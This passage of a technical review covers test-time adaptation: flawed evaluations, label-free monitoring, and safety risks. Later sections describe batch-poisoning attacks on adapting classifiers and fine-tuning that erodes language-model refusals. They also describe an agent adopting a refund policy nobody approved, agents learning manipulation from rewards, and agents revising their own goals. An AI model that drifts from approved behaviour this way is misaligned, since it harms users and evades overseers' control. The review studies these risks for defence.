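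Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, found the same problem in image recognition. One of their datasets contains photographs of 10,788 landmarks, in an order that imitates uploads to Wikimedia Commons. A program that never looked at a picture and only repeated the previous label was right 50% of the time, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. This doesn't even require long runs of the same landmark. If the average run has m pictures, the program is wrong only at the start of each run, so its accuracy is

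1 − 1/m

An average run of two pictures is enough for 50%.

Neural networks can also exploit such runs. Hammoud and colleagues trained only the last layer of a network on the most recent pictures. The network reached 82% accuracy on the next pictures in the stream, more than 30 points above the best published method they tested. At the end, its accuracy on pictures from the whole stream, including earlier ones, was only 5%.

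The researchers proposed fixing this by testing the network on pictures from slightly later in the stream, using the shortest gap at which repeating recent labels no longer worked. On this test, methods that retained old knowledge did best, and several that had seemed to adapt quickly did poorly.

In test-time adaptation, a program never receives the correct labels, so it cannot use the previous example's label as its next prediction. It can still repeat its own recent predictions, which are often nearly as useful when examples with the same label tend to arrive together.

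### Two figures for the same method

In their 2026 survey, Maharana and colleagues report an error of 62.5% for Tent on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Press and colleagues measured an accuracy of 15.6%, which is an error of 84.4%. Both figures are for a ResNet-50 with an initial error of 82.0%, and both papers describe one corruption following another without a reset. Tent removes nearly a quarter of the errors according to the survey, but raises the error by 2.4 percentage points according to Press and colleagues.

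The survey's figures come from other papers, and its table does not identify the experiment behind the 62.5%. Maharana and colleagues write that they follow the protocol of *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), which introduced CoTTA. But that paper reports an error of 66.5% for Tent, averaged over ten orders of the corruptions, so the 62.5% cannot come from it. The table compares the three sets of error rates, in per cent.

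| Source | Fixed model | Re-estimated statistics | Tent | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maharana and colleagues | 82.0 | 65.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
| *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* | 82.4 | 72.1 | 66.5 | 63.0 |
| Press and colleagues | 82.0 | 68.5 | 84.4 | 66.0 |

The length of the stream may explain much of the gap. Press and colleagues used 50,000 images for each corruption, so Tent made about 11,700 updates. *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025), which follows the CoTTA set-up, uses 5,000 images for each corruption, or about 1,170 updates. *Test-time Adaptation in the Dynamic World with Compound Domain Knowledge Management* (2022) also uses 5,000 and reports an error of 56.1% for Tent, although its source model had a lower error to begin with (74.5% before adaptation). Tent tends to improve at first and decline later, so a stream a tenth as long would make it look better. None of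 these figures comes from an experiment that changed only the length, so this explanation is unproven.

Re-estimating statistics for each batch carries nothing over to the next, so a longer stream should not affect this method's error. Yet that error ranges from 65.2% to 72.1%, so something besides stream length, such as the batch size or the choice of images, must also differ. CoTTA's results vary even more. Zhao and colleagues measured its error on ImageNet-C at 94.4%.

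On CIFAR-100-C, the survey gives Tent an error of 34.2%, compared with 46.5% for the fixed model. The paper whose protocol the survey follows reports an error of 60.9% for Tent on the same type of network. In that paper, Tent's error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption to 90.4% on the last, a collapse that the survey's table does not show.

Even within one paper, a change in the test stream can determine whether a method lowers or raises the error. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Tent more than halved the error on CIFAR-10-C when each corruption arrived suddenly at full strength. Resetting the model at every change of corruption lowered the error further, from 20.7% to 18.6%, but an operator would rarely know when to reset it. When each corruption grew and faded through all five severities, Tent raised the error from 24.8% to 30.7%, while re-estimating the normalization statistics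 lowered it to 13.7%.

### Medical scans

Medical imaging has the same problems, and mistakes there matter more. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 methods for segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to an organ, tumour or other structure. It covered seven types of image, including MRI, CT, ultrasound and chest X-rays, and used the same preparation and test procedure throughout. In the brain tumour test, for example, the model learned from 1,350 cases in a multi-centre collection and then adapted to 60 cases from sub-Saharan Africa.

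No approach was best for every type of image. Methods that alter the scan before it reaches the model were more stable when the scan's appearance changed mildly. Methods that align the network's features or constrain its predictions were better at tracing boundaries. Several methods became much less accurate when hospitals or devices differed greatly, which is when an operator would most want help.

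Yu and colleagues also criticise earlier tests. Some allow a method to accumulate statistics from one patient to the next and others forbid it, and some risk leaking source data or labels into the adaptation. Many report only the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted region A and the true region B:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A model that marks a 10,000-pixel liver perfectly but also marks a patch of 100 pixels elsewhere still scores 0.995. The benchmark therefore also measures how far the predicted outline lies from the true one.

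This comparison is fairer than most, but it uses only one pair of source and target datasets for each type of image, and some of the datasets are small. The CT test has 20 target cases from one French institute. A hospital with a different scanner would still need to run its own test.

### Controls for a credible test

These failures suggest six controls. Most are cheap, because the researchers already have the labels and the software.

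- Run the fixed source model on the same stream and under the same time limits. It also helps to include a stronger fixed model that needs about as much computation as the adaptive method.
- Include a simple method that returns to the source weights at regular intervals, such as RDumb, with the interval chosen before the test. A complicated method that cannot beat this baseline has not solved the problem of collapse.
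- Include a program that sees only past labels and repeats the latest one, or the most common of the last few. If it scores well, the stream's order is responsible for part of every other score, and the researchers should also report results on shuffled images.
- Choose all settings before the test, on source data or a different dataset, and state the rule. If the rule needs 100 labels from the new conditions, the fixed baseline should be allowed to use those labels too.
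- Repeat the test with several orders of the shifts, with shuffled and clustered classes, and with sudden and gradual changes. Maharana and colleagues warn that methods can exploit the fixed order of the standard test. Over the ten orders used by Press and colleagues, Tent's average accuracy was 15.6%, with a spread of ±3.5 points. If that is a standard deviation and the results follow a bell curve, about one order in four would have shown Tent beating the fixed model's 18.0%.
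- Use streams long enough to show a slow decline, and plot accuracy over time. An average can hide a collapse. A model that is 50% accurate for nine tenths of a stream and 1% accurate for the rest still averages 45%, but the operator is left with the model that is 1% accurate.

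## Can anyone tell, without labels, whether an adapting model still works?

An operator usually has to judge an adapting model from its inputs and outputs alone. The same unlabelled inputs can fit more than one set of correct answers, so any estimate of accuracy needs an assumption about how mistakes affect the outputs. Some of these assumptions hold while the model works but fail when it collapses, which is when the operator most needs a warning.

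### Confidence stops tracking accuracy

If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, a batch with an average confidence of 80% should contain about 80% correct predictions. Entropy minimisation makes average confidence an unreliable estimate of accuracy because it raises confidence in right and wrong predictions alike.

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) compared average confidence with true accuracy for six adaptation methods. On CIFAR-10-C, the two differed by 6.4 percentage points on average when each method was reset for every corruption. When the methods ran through all the corruptions without resets, the gap for Tent was 41.1 points. On CIFAR-100-C without resets, the gap was 58.3 points for Tent and 76.6 for EATA, and both methods failed.

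ATC, a method from 2022, instead uses a confidence threshold, chosen on labelled source data so that the share of images above it equals the model's accuracy. If 76% of source predictions are correct, 76% of source images lie above the threshold. ATC then estimates accuracy on new images as the share above the same threshold. But entropy minimisation can push wrong predictions over the threshold, so a threshold chosen before adaptation becomes unreliable afterwards. Press and colleagues found that even for an unadapted ResNet-50, ATC's error ranged from 0.15 percentage points on sketches to 99.9 points on deliberately disguised pictures, nearly all of which the network misclassified with high confidence.

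### Agreement between models

Lee and colleagues propose AETTA, a method that measures how often the predictions of ten slightly different copies of the adapted model disagree with those of the full model. It makes the copies using dropout, which switches off random parts of a layer's output.

If copies of a model behave like independently trained models and their votes match the true frequencies, their rate of disagreement equals their error rate. Suppose that for some kind of image, 70% of all possible copies answer "cat" and 30% answer "dog", and that 70% of such images are cats and 30% are dogs. A random copy is then wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and two random copies disagree with the same probability.

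In a collapsed model, every copy answers "geyser", so there is hardly any disagreement and the estimated accuracy is close to 100%. AETTA therefore multiplies the disagreement by

b = (E_avg / E_max)^(−3)

Here E_avg is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and E_max is its highest possible value. With this correction, the estimates for the runs without resets were off by 9.1 points for Tent on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100-C, they were off by 5.9 points for Tent and 4.2 for EATA. The estimates were less accurate elsewhere, with an error of 19.2 points for one adaptation method on ImageNet-C.

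The correction treats a narrow range of predictions as a sign of failure, but sometimes the data really do contain only a few classes. If a camera records only two of ten classes, in equal numbers, b is about 37. A disagreement of 2% then becomes an estimated error of 73%, even if every prediction is right.

Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to decide when to restore the source weights. This raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 points across six adaptation methods, compared with 8.7 points when the weights were reset each time the corruption actually changed. Nearly all the gain came from EATA and Tent, which were failing. For three methods that were working better, the resets lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points.

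A simpler check is to run the adapted model on labelled source images. In EATA's failed run on CIFAR-100-C, accuracy on source images was within 1.7 points of accuracy on the stream. For CoTTA, which had not failed, the two differed by 46.1 points. Labelled source images can therefore reveal a collapse, but they don't measure how well a working model handles the new conditions.

Another approach, agreement-on-the-line, compares separately trained models. Across many networks, accuracy on source data and accuracy on shifted data often fall on a straight line after a conversion by Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. The rates at which pairs of networks agree often fall on the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so an operator can use it to find the slope a and the intercept b in

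Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

With a = 0.75 and b = 0, for example, a source accuracy of 95% corresponds to about 89% on the new data.

Some shifts produce no such line. For example, networks with similar source accuracies can differ by tens of points on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that adaptation restores the line. After adaptation with Tent, the networks' accuracies fitted a line almost perfectly, and the error of the accuracy estimates on these images fell from 12.0 to 2.3 points. Adaptation seems to reduce the shift to a change of scale in the network's features, and theory predicts a line for shifts of that kind.

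The operator has to run and adapt several networks and needs labelled source data. The results also provide little evidence about collapse. On vision transformers, Kim and colleagues used only SAR because the other methods collapsed.

### Weighted label flips

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press and colleagues turned their findings about clusters into an accuracy estimate. If the images' embeddings are already well clustered, entropy minimisation should change few predictions, and good clustering usually goes with high accuracy. The method records a model's predictions for 1,000 images, adapts the model with RDumb for 1,000 steps and then classifies the same images again. Each changed label counts according to the model's original confidence:

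WF = Σ c_i, summed over the images whose label changed

Here c_i is the image's rank in confidence, from 0 for the least confident prediction to 1 for the most confident. Press and colleagues fitted a curve to datasets with known labels:

estimated accuracy (%) = 0.00036 · WF² − 0.32 · WF + 75.66

With no changes, the estimated accuracy is 75.7%, close to ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images. At a score of 100, the estimate is 47.3%. The curve never falls below about 4.5%, so the estimate can never be zero.

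The mean error over 23 datasets was 5.75 percentage points. The table compares this with other methods on the same ResNet-50, also in percentage points.

| Estimate based on | Mean error | Error on the worst dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 26.0 | 99.9 |
| Change in average confidence from source data (DoC) | 22.3 | 96.3 |
| Confidence threshold (ATC) | 11.8 | 99.9 |
| Distance between source and new outputs (COT) | 8.2 | 30.4 |
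| Weighted flips | 5.8 | 21.6 |

The method fails when wrong predictions are stable. Its largest errors were 21.6 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, and 18.1 points on pictures of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where every available answer is wrong.

A more basic limitation for monitoring adaptation is that the curve relates label flips to the accuracy of the model before it adapted. A good score means the source model could already handle the new images, but the adapted model may still be failing.

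### An alarm for constant checking

An operator may not need to know the exact accuracy, only whether errors have passed an acceptable limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, built an alarm for this purpose. It tracks the running risk, the average expected error since release:

R̄_t = (1/t) Σ R_k(p_k)

R_k(p_k) is the expected error of the model at step k on the data at that step. The limit is the source model's error on source data plus a tolerance ε, which is usually 5 points.

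Because this is an average over the whole history, a long good record delays the alarm. Suppose the limit is 25% and a model's error has been 20% for 1,000 batches. If the model then gets everything wrong, the average passes the limit after 67 more batches. If its error rises only to 35%, the average takes 500 batches to reach the limit, or 5,000 if the good record lasted 10,000 batches. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) describes a test that tracks the current risk instead, but the test needs labels.

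The alarm also has to allow for repeated checking. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of being wrong at one chosen moment, and someone who checks after every batch gives chance many more opportunities to cause a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues use a confidence sequence, a lower bound L_t that stays below the running risk at every step with a set probability. For the source error, which they measure only once, an ordinary upper bound U is enough. The alarm sounds when

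L_t > U + ε

In the experiments, the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%. This limit is generous, and a stricter one would delay genuine alarms. With 1,000 source images, the usual form of Hoeffding's inequality puts U about 4 points above the measured source error. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm therefore sounds only when L_t is about 9 points above the measured source error.

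To replace the missing labels, the monitor uses the model's uncertainty, 1 minus its highest class probability. It flags every input whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and calculates

lower bound on error = share of new inputs flagged − share of source inputs flagged but classified correctly

If the monitor flags 35% of new inputs, and 4% of source inputs were flagged although the model was right, the model's error on the new data should be at least 35% − 4% = 31%. This holds only if the share of new inputs flagged by mistake is no more than 4% plus the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor misses. If 10% of new inputs are flagged by mistake and 2% are missed errors, the true error is 35% − 10% + 2% = 27%, so the bound of 31% is too high and could cause a false alarm.

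Tent steadily lowers uncertainty, so a fixed threshold would soon be useless. After each update, the monitor runs the adapted model on labelled source images and chooses the threshold that best separates right from wrong predictions. This probably explains how it can detect a collapse. A collapsed model also gets the source images wrong, so the threshold falls until even slight uncertainty counts as a warning. The monitor could still miss a model that becomes confidently wrong only on new images. The procedure also takes a lot of computation because it runs the model on 1,000 source images for every batch of 32 new ones, though 100 source images worked almost as well.

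Schirmer and colleagues tested Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT on four streams, with 20 runs each. The alarm correctly stayed silent on clean ImageNet photographs. On photographs with Gaussian noise at severity 5, it sounded within 25 steps for every method. It also detected the rise in error when a classifier trained on school portraits from 1930 to 1969 was tested on portraits from 1970 to 2013. On satellite images from 2015 to 2017, the error rose but remained within the limit, and the alarm stayed silent.

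In another test, they made Tent collapse by adapting it to mildly noisy images with a learning rate of 0.1. They raised the tolerance to 20 points so that the noise alone would not trigger the alarm. The alarm went off shortly after the model began to give every image the same label. It failed under severe shifts for methods that adapt only the final layer. For those methods, the distance from an image's features to the nearest class worked better than uncertainty.

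The assumption about false flags held in nearly all the tests with adapting models, apart from small violations early on. But checking it requires labels from the new data, so an operator without them cannot confirm that the guarantee applies.

### Wider intervals after mistakes

If the correct outcome becomes known after each prediction, a system can use it to adjust how much uncertainty it reports. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, turns any model's forecast into an interval and widens it after a miss. If α is the target miss rate, the method makes each interval wide enough to have covered a share 1 − α_t of recent forecast errors, and updates the level α_t after every outcome:

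α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the speed of adjustment.

Suppose a hospital forecasts daily admissions and wants 90% of its intervals to contain the true number, so α = 0.1. Recent errors are spread evenly between 0 and 20 patients, and γ is 0.05.

| Day | Level α_t | Interval around the forecast | Outcome | Next level |
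|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ±18.0 | Inside | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | ±17.9 | Outside | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | ±18.8 | Outside | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | ±19.7 | Outside | −0.030 |

When the level is below zero, the interval covers every possible number of patients. It can't miss, so the level rises by 0.005 a day, and the hospital gets six useless intervals in a row before the level is back at zero.

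These unlimited intervals are also why the method can guarantee its long-run miss rate. Over T predictions, the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This holds however the data change, and even if the underlying model changes too. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments, which gives a bound of 18 points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000. In a test on stock-market volatility, coverage over two-year windows strayed from 90% by about as much as expected from random variation alone, while a fixed level failed badly for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. They show results for four of 12 stocks, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive method worked on all 12.

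The guarantee applies only to average coverage. A system could cover exactly 90% of outcomes by giving an unlimited interval nine times in ten and an empty one otherwise. Gibbs and Candès also proved a result about coverage over shorter periods, but according to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), it assumes that nobody refits the model, which rules out adaptation. The 2022 paper removes this condition.

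Controlling the average too tightly can make individual intervals worse. With a target of 10%, a perfectly calibrated system will have about 1,000 misses in 10,000 predictions, give or take 30 by chance. To keep the total closer to 1,000 than that, a method has to adjust intervals that were already right. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) proved in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a method can keep the average within the range of chance without increasing the rate at which errors accumulate, but that any tighter control increases it. With a constant γ, the intervals keep fluctuating even when the data are stable.

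### Late and missing labels

Adaptive conformal inference suits forecasts because the outcome eventually becomes known. If the outcome arrives τ steps late, the update from one prediction can only affect the prediction τ steps later. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to running τ separate copies of the method in turn, each learning from only one outcome in every τ. The bound on the long-run miss rate becomes roughly τ times as large. With γ = 0.005 and 10,000 predictions, a delay of 14 steps raises the bound from 1.8 to 25 percentage points.

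The harm in practice depends on how long errors stay similar. A correlation of 0.95 between successive errors is still 0.60 after ten steps, so an outcome that arrives ten steps late is still informative, but a correlation of 0.6 falls below 0.01 over the same delay. El Halabi and Brandt also report the worst stretches of 100 and 250 predictions to expose bad periods.

Some labels never arrive. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that cannot track every pending prediction and must choose which to follow and for how long. In other cases, the prediction determines whether the label becomes known. A shop, for example, may learn which product a customer wanted only if it suggested that product. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) deals with this situation, in which the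 feedback reveals a miss but not the right answer. An operator who calculated accuracy only from the labels that came back would overestimate it. If someone can supply labels on demand, the system can choose when to request them, as in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026).

### How many labels does an audit need?

The most direct check is to pick cases at random and have a person label them. If a share p of n audited predictions is correct, the 95% margin of error is about

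1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The table applies this to a model that was 80% accurate at release and treats that figure as exact. The last column gives the decline that an audit would detect four times in five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Cases labelled | Margin of error, in points | Detectable decline, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 | 10.5 |
| 400 | ±3.9 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 | 3.2 |
| 2,500 | ±1.6 | 2.0 |

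Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. If the operator compares two audits of equal size, the detectable decline is about 1.4 times as large, because both estimates are uncertain. A weekly audit with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise two or three false alarms a year, so regular audits need a confidence sequence or a stricter limit.

A collapse is much easier to detect. A model that is still 80% accurate would get two or fewer of ten randomly chosen cases right in only about one in 13,000 audits, so ten labels are usually enough to show that a model has stopped working.

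An audit of an adapting model's predictions from last month measures how well the model performed with the weights it had then. To test the current weights, the operator has to run recent labelled cases through a frozen copy of the current model.

Unlabelled data can make a small audit more informative. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to label the unaudited cases provisionally, then uses the audited cases to correct the error estimate. For example, the provisional labels might imply an error of 18% on the unaudited cases and 15% on the audited ones. If the true labels show an error of 22% on the audited cases, the provisional labels underestimate it by 7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 18% + 7% = 25%.

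In one test, they gradually added noise to the images reaching a fixed classifier, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The running error passed the limit at step 600. Their alarm sounded at about step 760, and one that used only the labelled images sounded at about step 800. Using the unlabelled images therefore reduced the number of labels needed by about 40, but their alarm still needed about 160 after the error passed the limit. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free alarm, designed for adapting models, did not sound during the test.

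Random audits can also miss failures in rare cases. If 2% of scans contain a tumour, a sample of 400 includes about eight tumour cases. A model that started missing every tumour would lose at most two points of overall accuracy, well below the five-point decline that an audit of this size can detect. The operator has to audit tumour cases separately and find enough of them without relying on the model's predictions.

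## How can adaptation make a system less safe?

A fixed classifier treats each input separately. When a classifier adapts after release, one person's inputs can change the answers that someone else receives, and the classifier can later train on its own wrong predictions.

### Hostile inputs in a shared batch

Suppose five images from different users share a batch, and one feature in a normalisation layer has values of 4, 5, 5 and 6 for the first four. If the fifth image has a value of 30, the batch mean is 10 instead of 5, and the other four images all fall below the mean. Later layers may then classify them differently, although nobody has altered them. With stored statistics, the fifth image would affect only its own prediction. Gradient steps can also let one user's image affect other users' predictions, because all users share the updated weights.

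*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) measured how much an attacker could gain from this. In each trial, the attacker tried to make the model give one particular image a chosen wrong label by adding malicious images to the same batch of 200. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the attacker succeeded.

| Test images | Malicious images | Re-estimated statistics | Tent |
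|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9 | 23.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8 | 83.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8 | 75.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5 | 98.7 |

An attacker could also target all users at once. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised Tent's error on the other users' images from 45.5% to 75.0%. An attack that targets a single image is harder to notice. One version on CIFAR-10-C succeeded more than 75% of the time and lowered accuracy on the remaining images by only about 2 points, a drop that an audit of 400 cases would probably miss.

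These results assume an attacker, perhaps an insider, who knows the model's current weights and can see the other images in the batch. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) tested attacks by an outsider who knows only the original weights and cannot see other users' images. Under these limits, a version of the attack by Wu and colleagues raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C only from 19.7% to 26.0%. But attacks designed for these limits did far more damage. The table shows the error on other users' images, in per cent, under the most damaging attack for each method when the malicious inputs were spread evenly through the stream.

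| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attacked | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 43.8 | 43.8 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Tent | 19.7 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 78.0 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 26.8 | 61.3 | 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 | 63.0 | 68.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 19.1 | 53.4 | 59.9 |

The harm from an attack depends heavily on the adaptation method. Tent became much worse than the fixed model on CIFAR-10-C, while CoTTA and ROID lost only 2 or 3 points. Attacks that arrived in bursts generally did somewhat more harm, and raised CoTTA's error to 20.9% on CIFAR-10-C and 72.4% on ImageNet-C. With either timing, every adapting model was still more accurate on ImageNet-C than the fixed model. Su and colleagues attribute much of this robustness to slow averaging of the weights, and also recommend confidence filters, distorted copies of each image and random restoration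 of source weights. Researchers had introduced most of these measures to prevent collapse.

Filters alone are not enough, because malicious images can pass through them. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *MedBN* that these images tended to receive confident predictions and still made up at least 15% of each batch after filtering, compared with 20% before. Their defence replaces the batch mean with the median, which stays within the range of the non-malicious values as long as these are in the majority. In the five-image example, the median is 5 whether the malicious value is 30 or 300. However, the method still calculates the spread by averaging, so one extreme value can inflate it. Using a median for the spread as well gave a strong defence but substantially reduced the model's ordinary performance.

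Wu and colleagues mixed the stored statistics with those of the batch and used only the stored ones in some later layers. This cut the attack's success rate by about 50% for a standard model, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, an attacker could compensate by adding more images. A more recent defence, in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), withstood attacks prepared on a substitute model but failed against an attack designed to get around it. An operator who can't trust every user can adapt the model to each input separately and then reset it, so that one user's input doesn't affect another's results, though this usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

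### Safeguards in the same weights

Updates can also do damage when no one intends it. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. This training adjusts the same weights that store the model's other abilities, so a later update to those abilities can also weaken its refusals.

As with the rotation task, a training step that lowers one loss raises another if their gradients point in broadly opposite directions. Learning a new task can therefore make refusals slightly less reliable, even when the training data is harmless. For example, a set of cookery questions contains nothing the model should refuse, so the task loss doesn't penalise the model for becoming less reliable at refusing.

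In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found that test-time training can weaken a language model's refusals. They also cite earlier studies in which standard fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, quickly undid safety training. How much safety is lost in everyday use will depend on the data, the number of training steps and how long the changes last. If the software discards an adapter after each answer, small losses cannot build up from one user to the next.

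Self-improving models add the risk that the system measures only the ability it is trying to improve. Fan and colleagues let models edit their own weights, and later added a check that used only mathematics problems. The check could catch an edit that ruined a model's arithmetic, but not one that left its arithmetic intact and made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Written memory can change how an agent behaves without changing its weights. Suppose a shop's agent gets better ratings when it approves refunds without asking for a receipt, and it saves a note to keep doing so. Each later conversation starts with that note in the context, so the agent now follows a refund policy that nobody at the shop approved. An employee can read the note and delete it, but could not do that if the habit were stored in millions of weights.

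*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay about agents that keep learning after release, predicts larger changes. Developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behavior, but they have less control over what an agent learns on the job. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and an agent rewarded for sales might similarly become manipulative. The essay cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a badly chosen objective, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary jobs would supply one.

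The essay also predicts that agents may revise their own goals. An agent trained to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where the two conflict, and may settle them by ranking one above the other. A model without memory loses this conclusion when the conversation ends, but an agent that keeps learning could apply it from then on. This argument is a forecast, and researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals in this way. The risk is greater if nothing limits how far updates can move the model from the version its developers tested.

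Some developers also leave dangerous information out of the training data. An agent that learns from what it reads could acquire this information later. Developers can filter a whole dataset before a conventional training run, but a harmful collection is harder to recognise when its examples arrive one at a time.

### Predictions that become labels

Harmful data can come from users or from the agent's work, but a model can also create them by influencing the outcomes it later learns from.

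Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. If the doctors trust it, they may give palliative care, which relieves symptoms, instead of treatment that could have saved the patient. The patient then dies, so the record shows a correct prediction, and the next update trains the model on that record. Wrongly predicting survival doesn't change the recorded outcome in the simulation, because a patient who would die despite treatment still dies.

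The starting model raised false alarms for 20% of the patients who would survive. Out of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive with normal care, so the model wrongly flags 180. In the worst case, the doctors follow every prediction and all 180 die. The table shows how this changes the model's apparent performance, assuming it also correctly flags 70 of the 100 patients who would have died anyway.

| | With normal care | In the hospital's records |
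|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 280 |
| Share of flagged patients who die | 28% | 100% |
| Share of deaths that the model predicted | 70% | 89% |
| Share of survivors whom the model flagged | 20% | 0% |

The model looks almost perfect because its mistakes have changed the answers used to mark it.

Now suppose the developers train a new model only on these records and set its cut-off so that it flags 20% of recorded survivors. Among the next 1,000 patients, a model that has learned the pattern perfectly flags everyone resembling the earlier 180, plus 20% of the other 720. That makes 180 + 144 = 324 false alarms, or 36% of the patients who would survive with normal care. If this repeats, the false-alarm rate after n updates is

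1 − 0.8^(n+1)

which reaches 74% after five updates.

This calculation is deliberately extreme, but the false-alarm rate also kept rising in the simulation by Adam and colleagues when doctors followed every prediction. In one test, the AUC hardly changed. This common summary score measures how reliably a model ranks patients who die above those who survive. The ranking stayed much the same while the cut-off moved, so someone who watched only the AUC would have missed the problem.

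When the loop turned false alarms into labels, the usual advice to update the model no longer held. A model trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and then left fixed did better than one the researchers updated every year, although the updated model did much better with clean labels. Taking a single gradient step on the newest data, normally the quickest way to follow a real shift, raised false alarms the most. Retraining on all the data, including the original set, limited the rise. The most effective correction was to exclude from later training every patient the model had flagged. The loop also slowed when doctors followed only some of the predictions.

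In a later paper, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, looked for ways to repair the labels. If developers know the false-alarm rate γ from before release, they can estimate the number of corrupted labels as

recorded survivors × γ/(1 − γ)

In the example, this gives 720 × 0.2/0.8 = 180. Identifying those 180 is much harder. On a set of credit records, three methods for detecting labels corrupted in this way did no better than chance. Hospitals often run a silent trial first, in which doctors cannot see the predictions, but such a trial can't reveal the problem because the predictions don't affect care.

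Both papers are simulations, and the second assumes that every false alarm becomes a label. Evidence from a working hospital suggests a smaller effect. Since October 2020, CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about patients at risk of getting worse. A successful warning can corrupt the data, because if treatment keeps the patient well, the record appears to show a false alarm. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, followed up 100 consecutive alerts and used the results to simulate retraining. They estimated that any one retraining would lower AUC by less than 2%, although the losses add up over time.

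Other simulations produced larger losses. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes one in which a model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of unaffected patients it correctly leaves unflagged, after a single retraining. When two models influenced care at the same hospital, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The mechanism is well established, but its strength depends on how often predictions change treatment and how often those changes alter the outcome.

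Feedback loops also occur outside medicine. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies classifiers retrained on both human labels and labels from earlier versions of the model. The classifiers became more accurate, but their biases also grew stronger, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have approved the update.

Even a fixed model can affect the outcomes it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives a patient a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves an artificial-lung treatment for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't receive it and dies. A fixed model would keep excluding such patients, even if the treatment improved. Retraining would make matters worse by lowering their predicted survival to zero. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling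 prophecies* shows that a model can cause this kind of harm without being updated or becoming less accurate.

### Copies that grow apart

If a company gives each customer a separate adapting copy of a model, the copies soon become many different systems under one name. Copies can diverge even when they receive the same data, as they did in repeated runs by Shamsi and colleagues that differed only in the random seed. Learning from different customers adds another source of variation.

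Suppose each of 1,000 copies has an independent 0.1% chance of developing a serious fault. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

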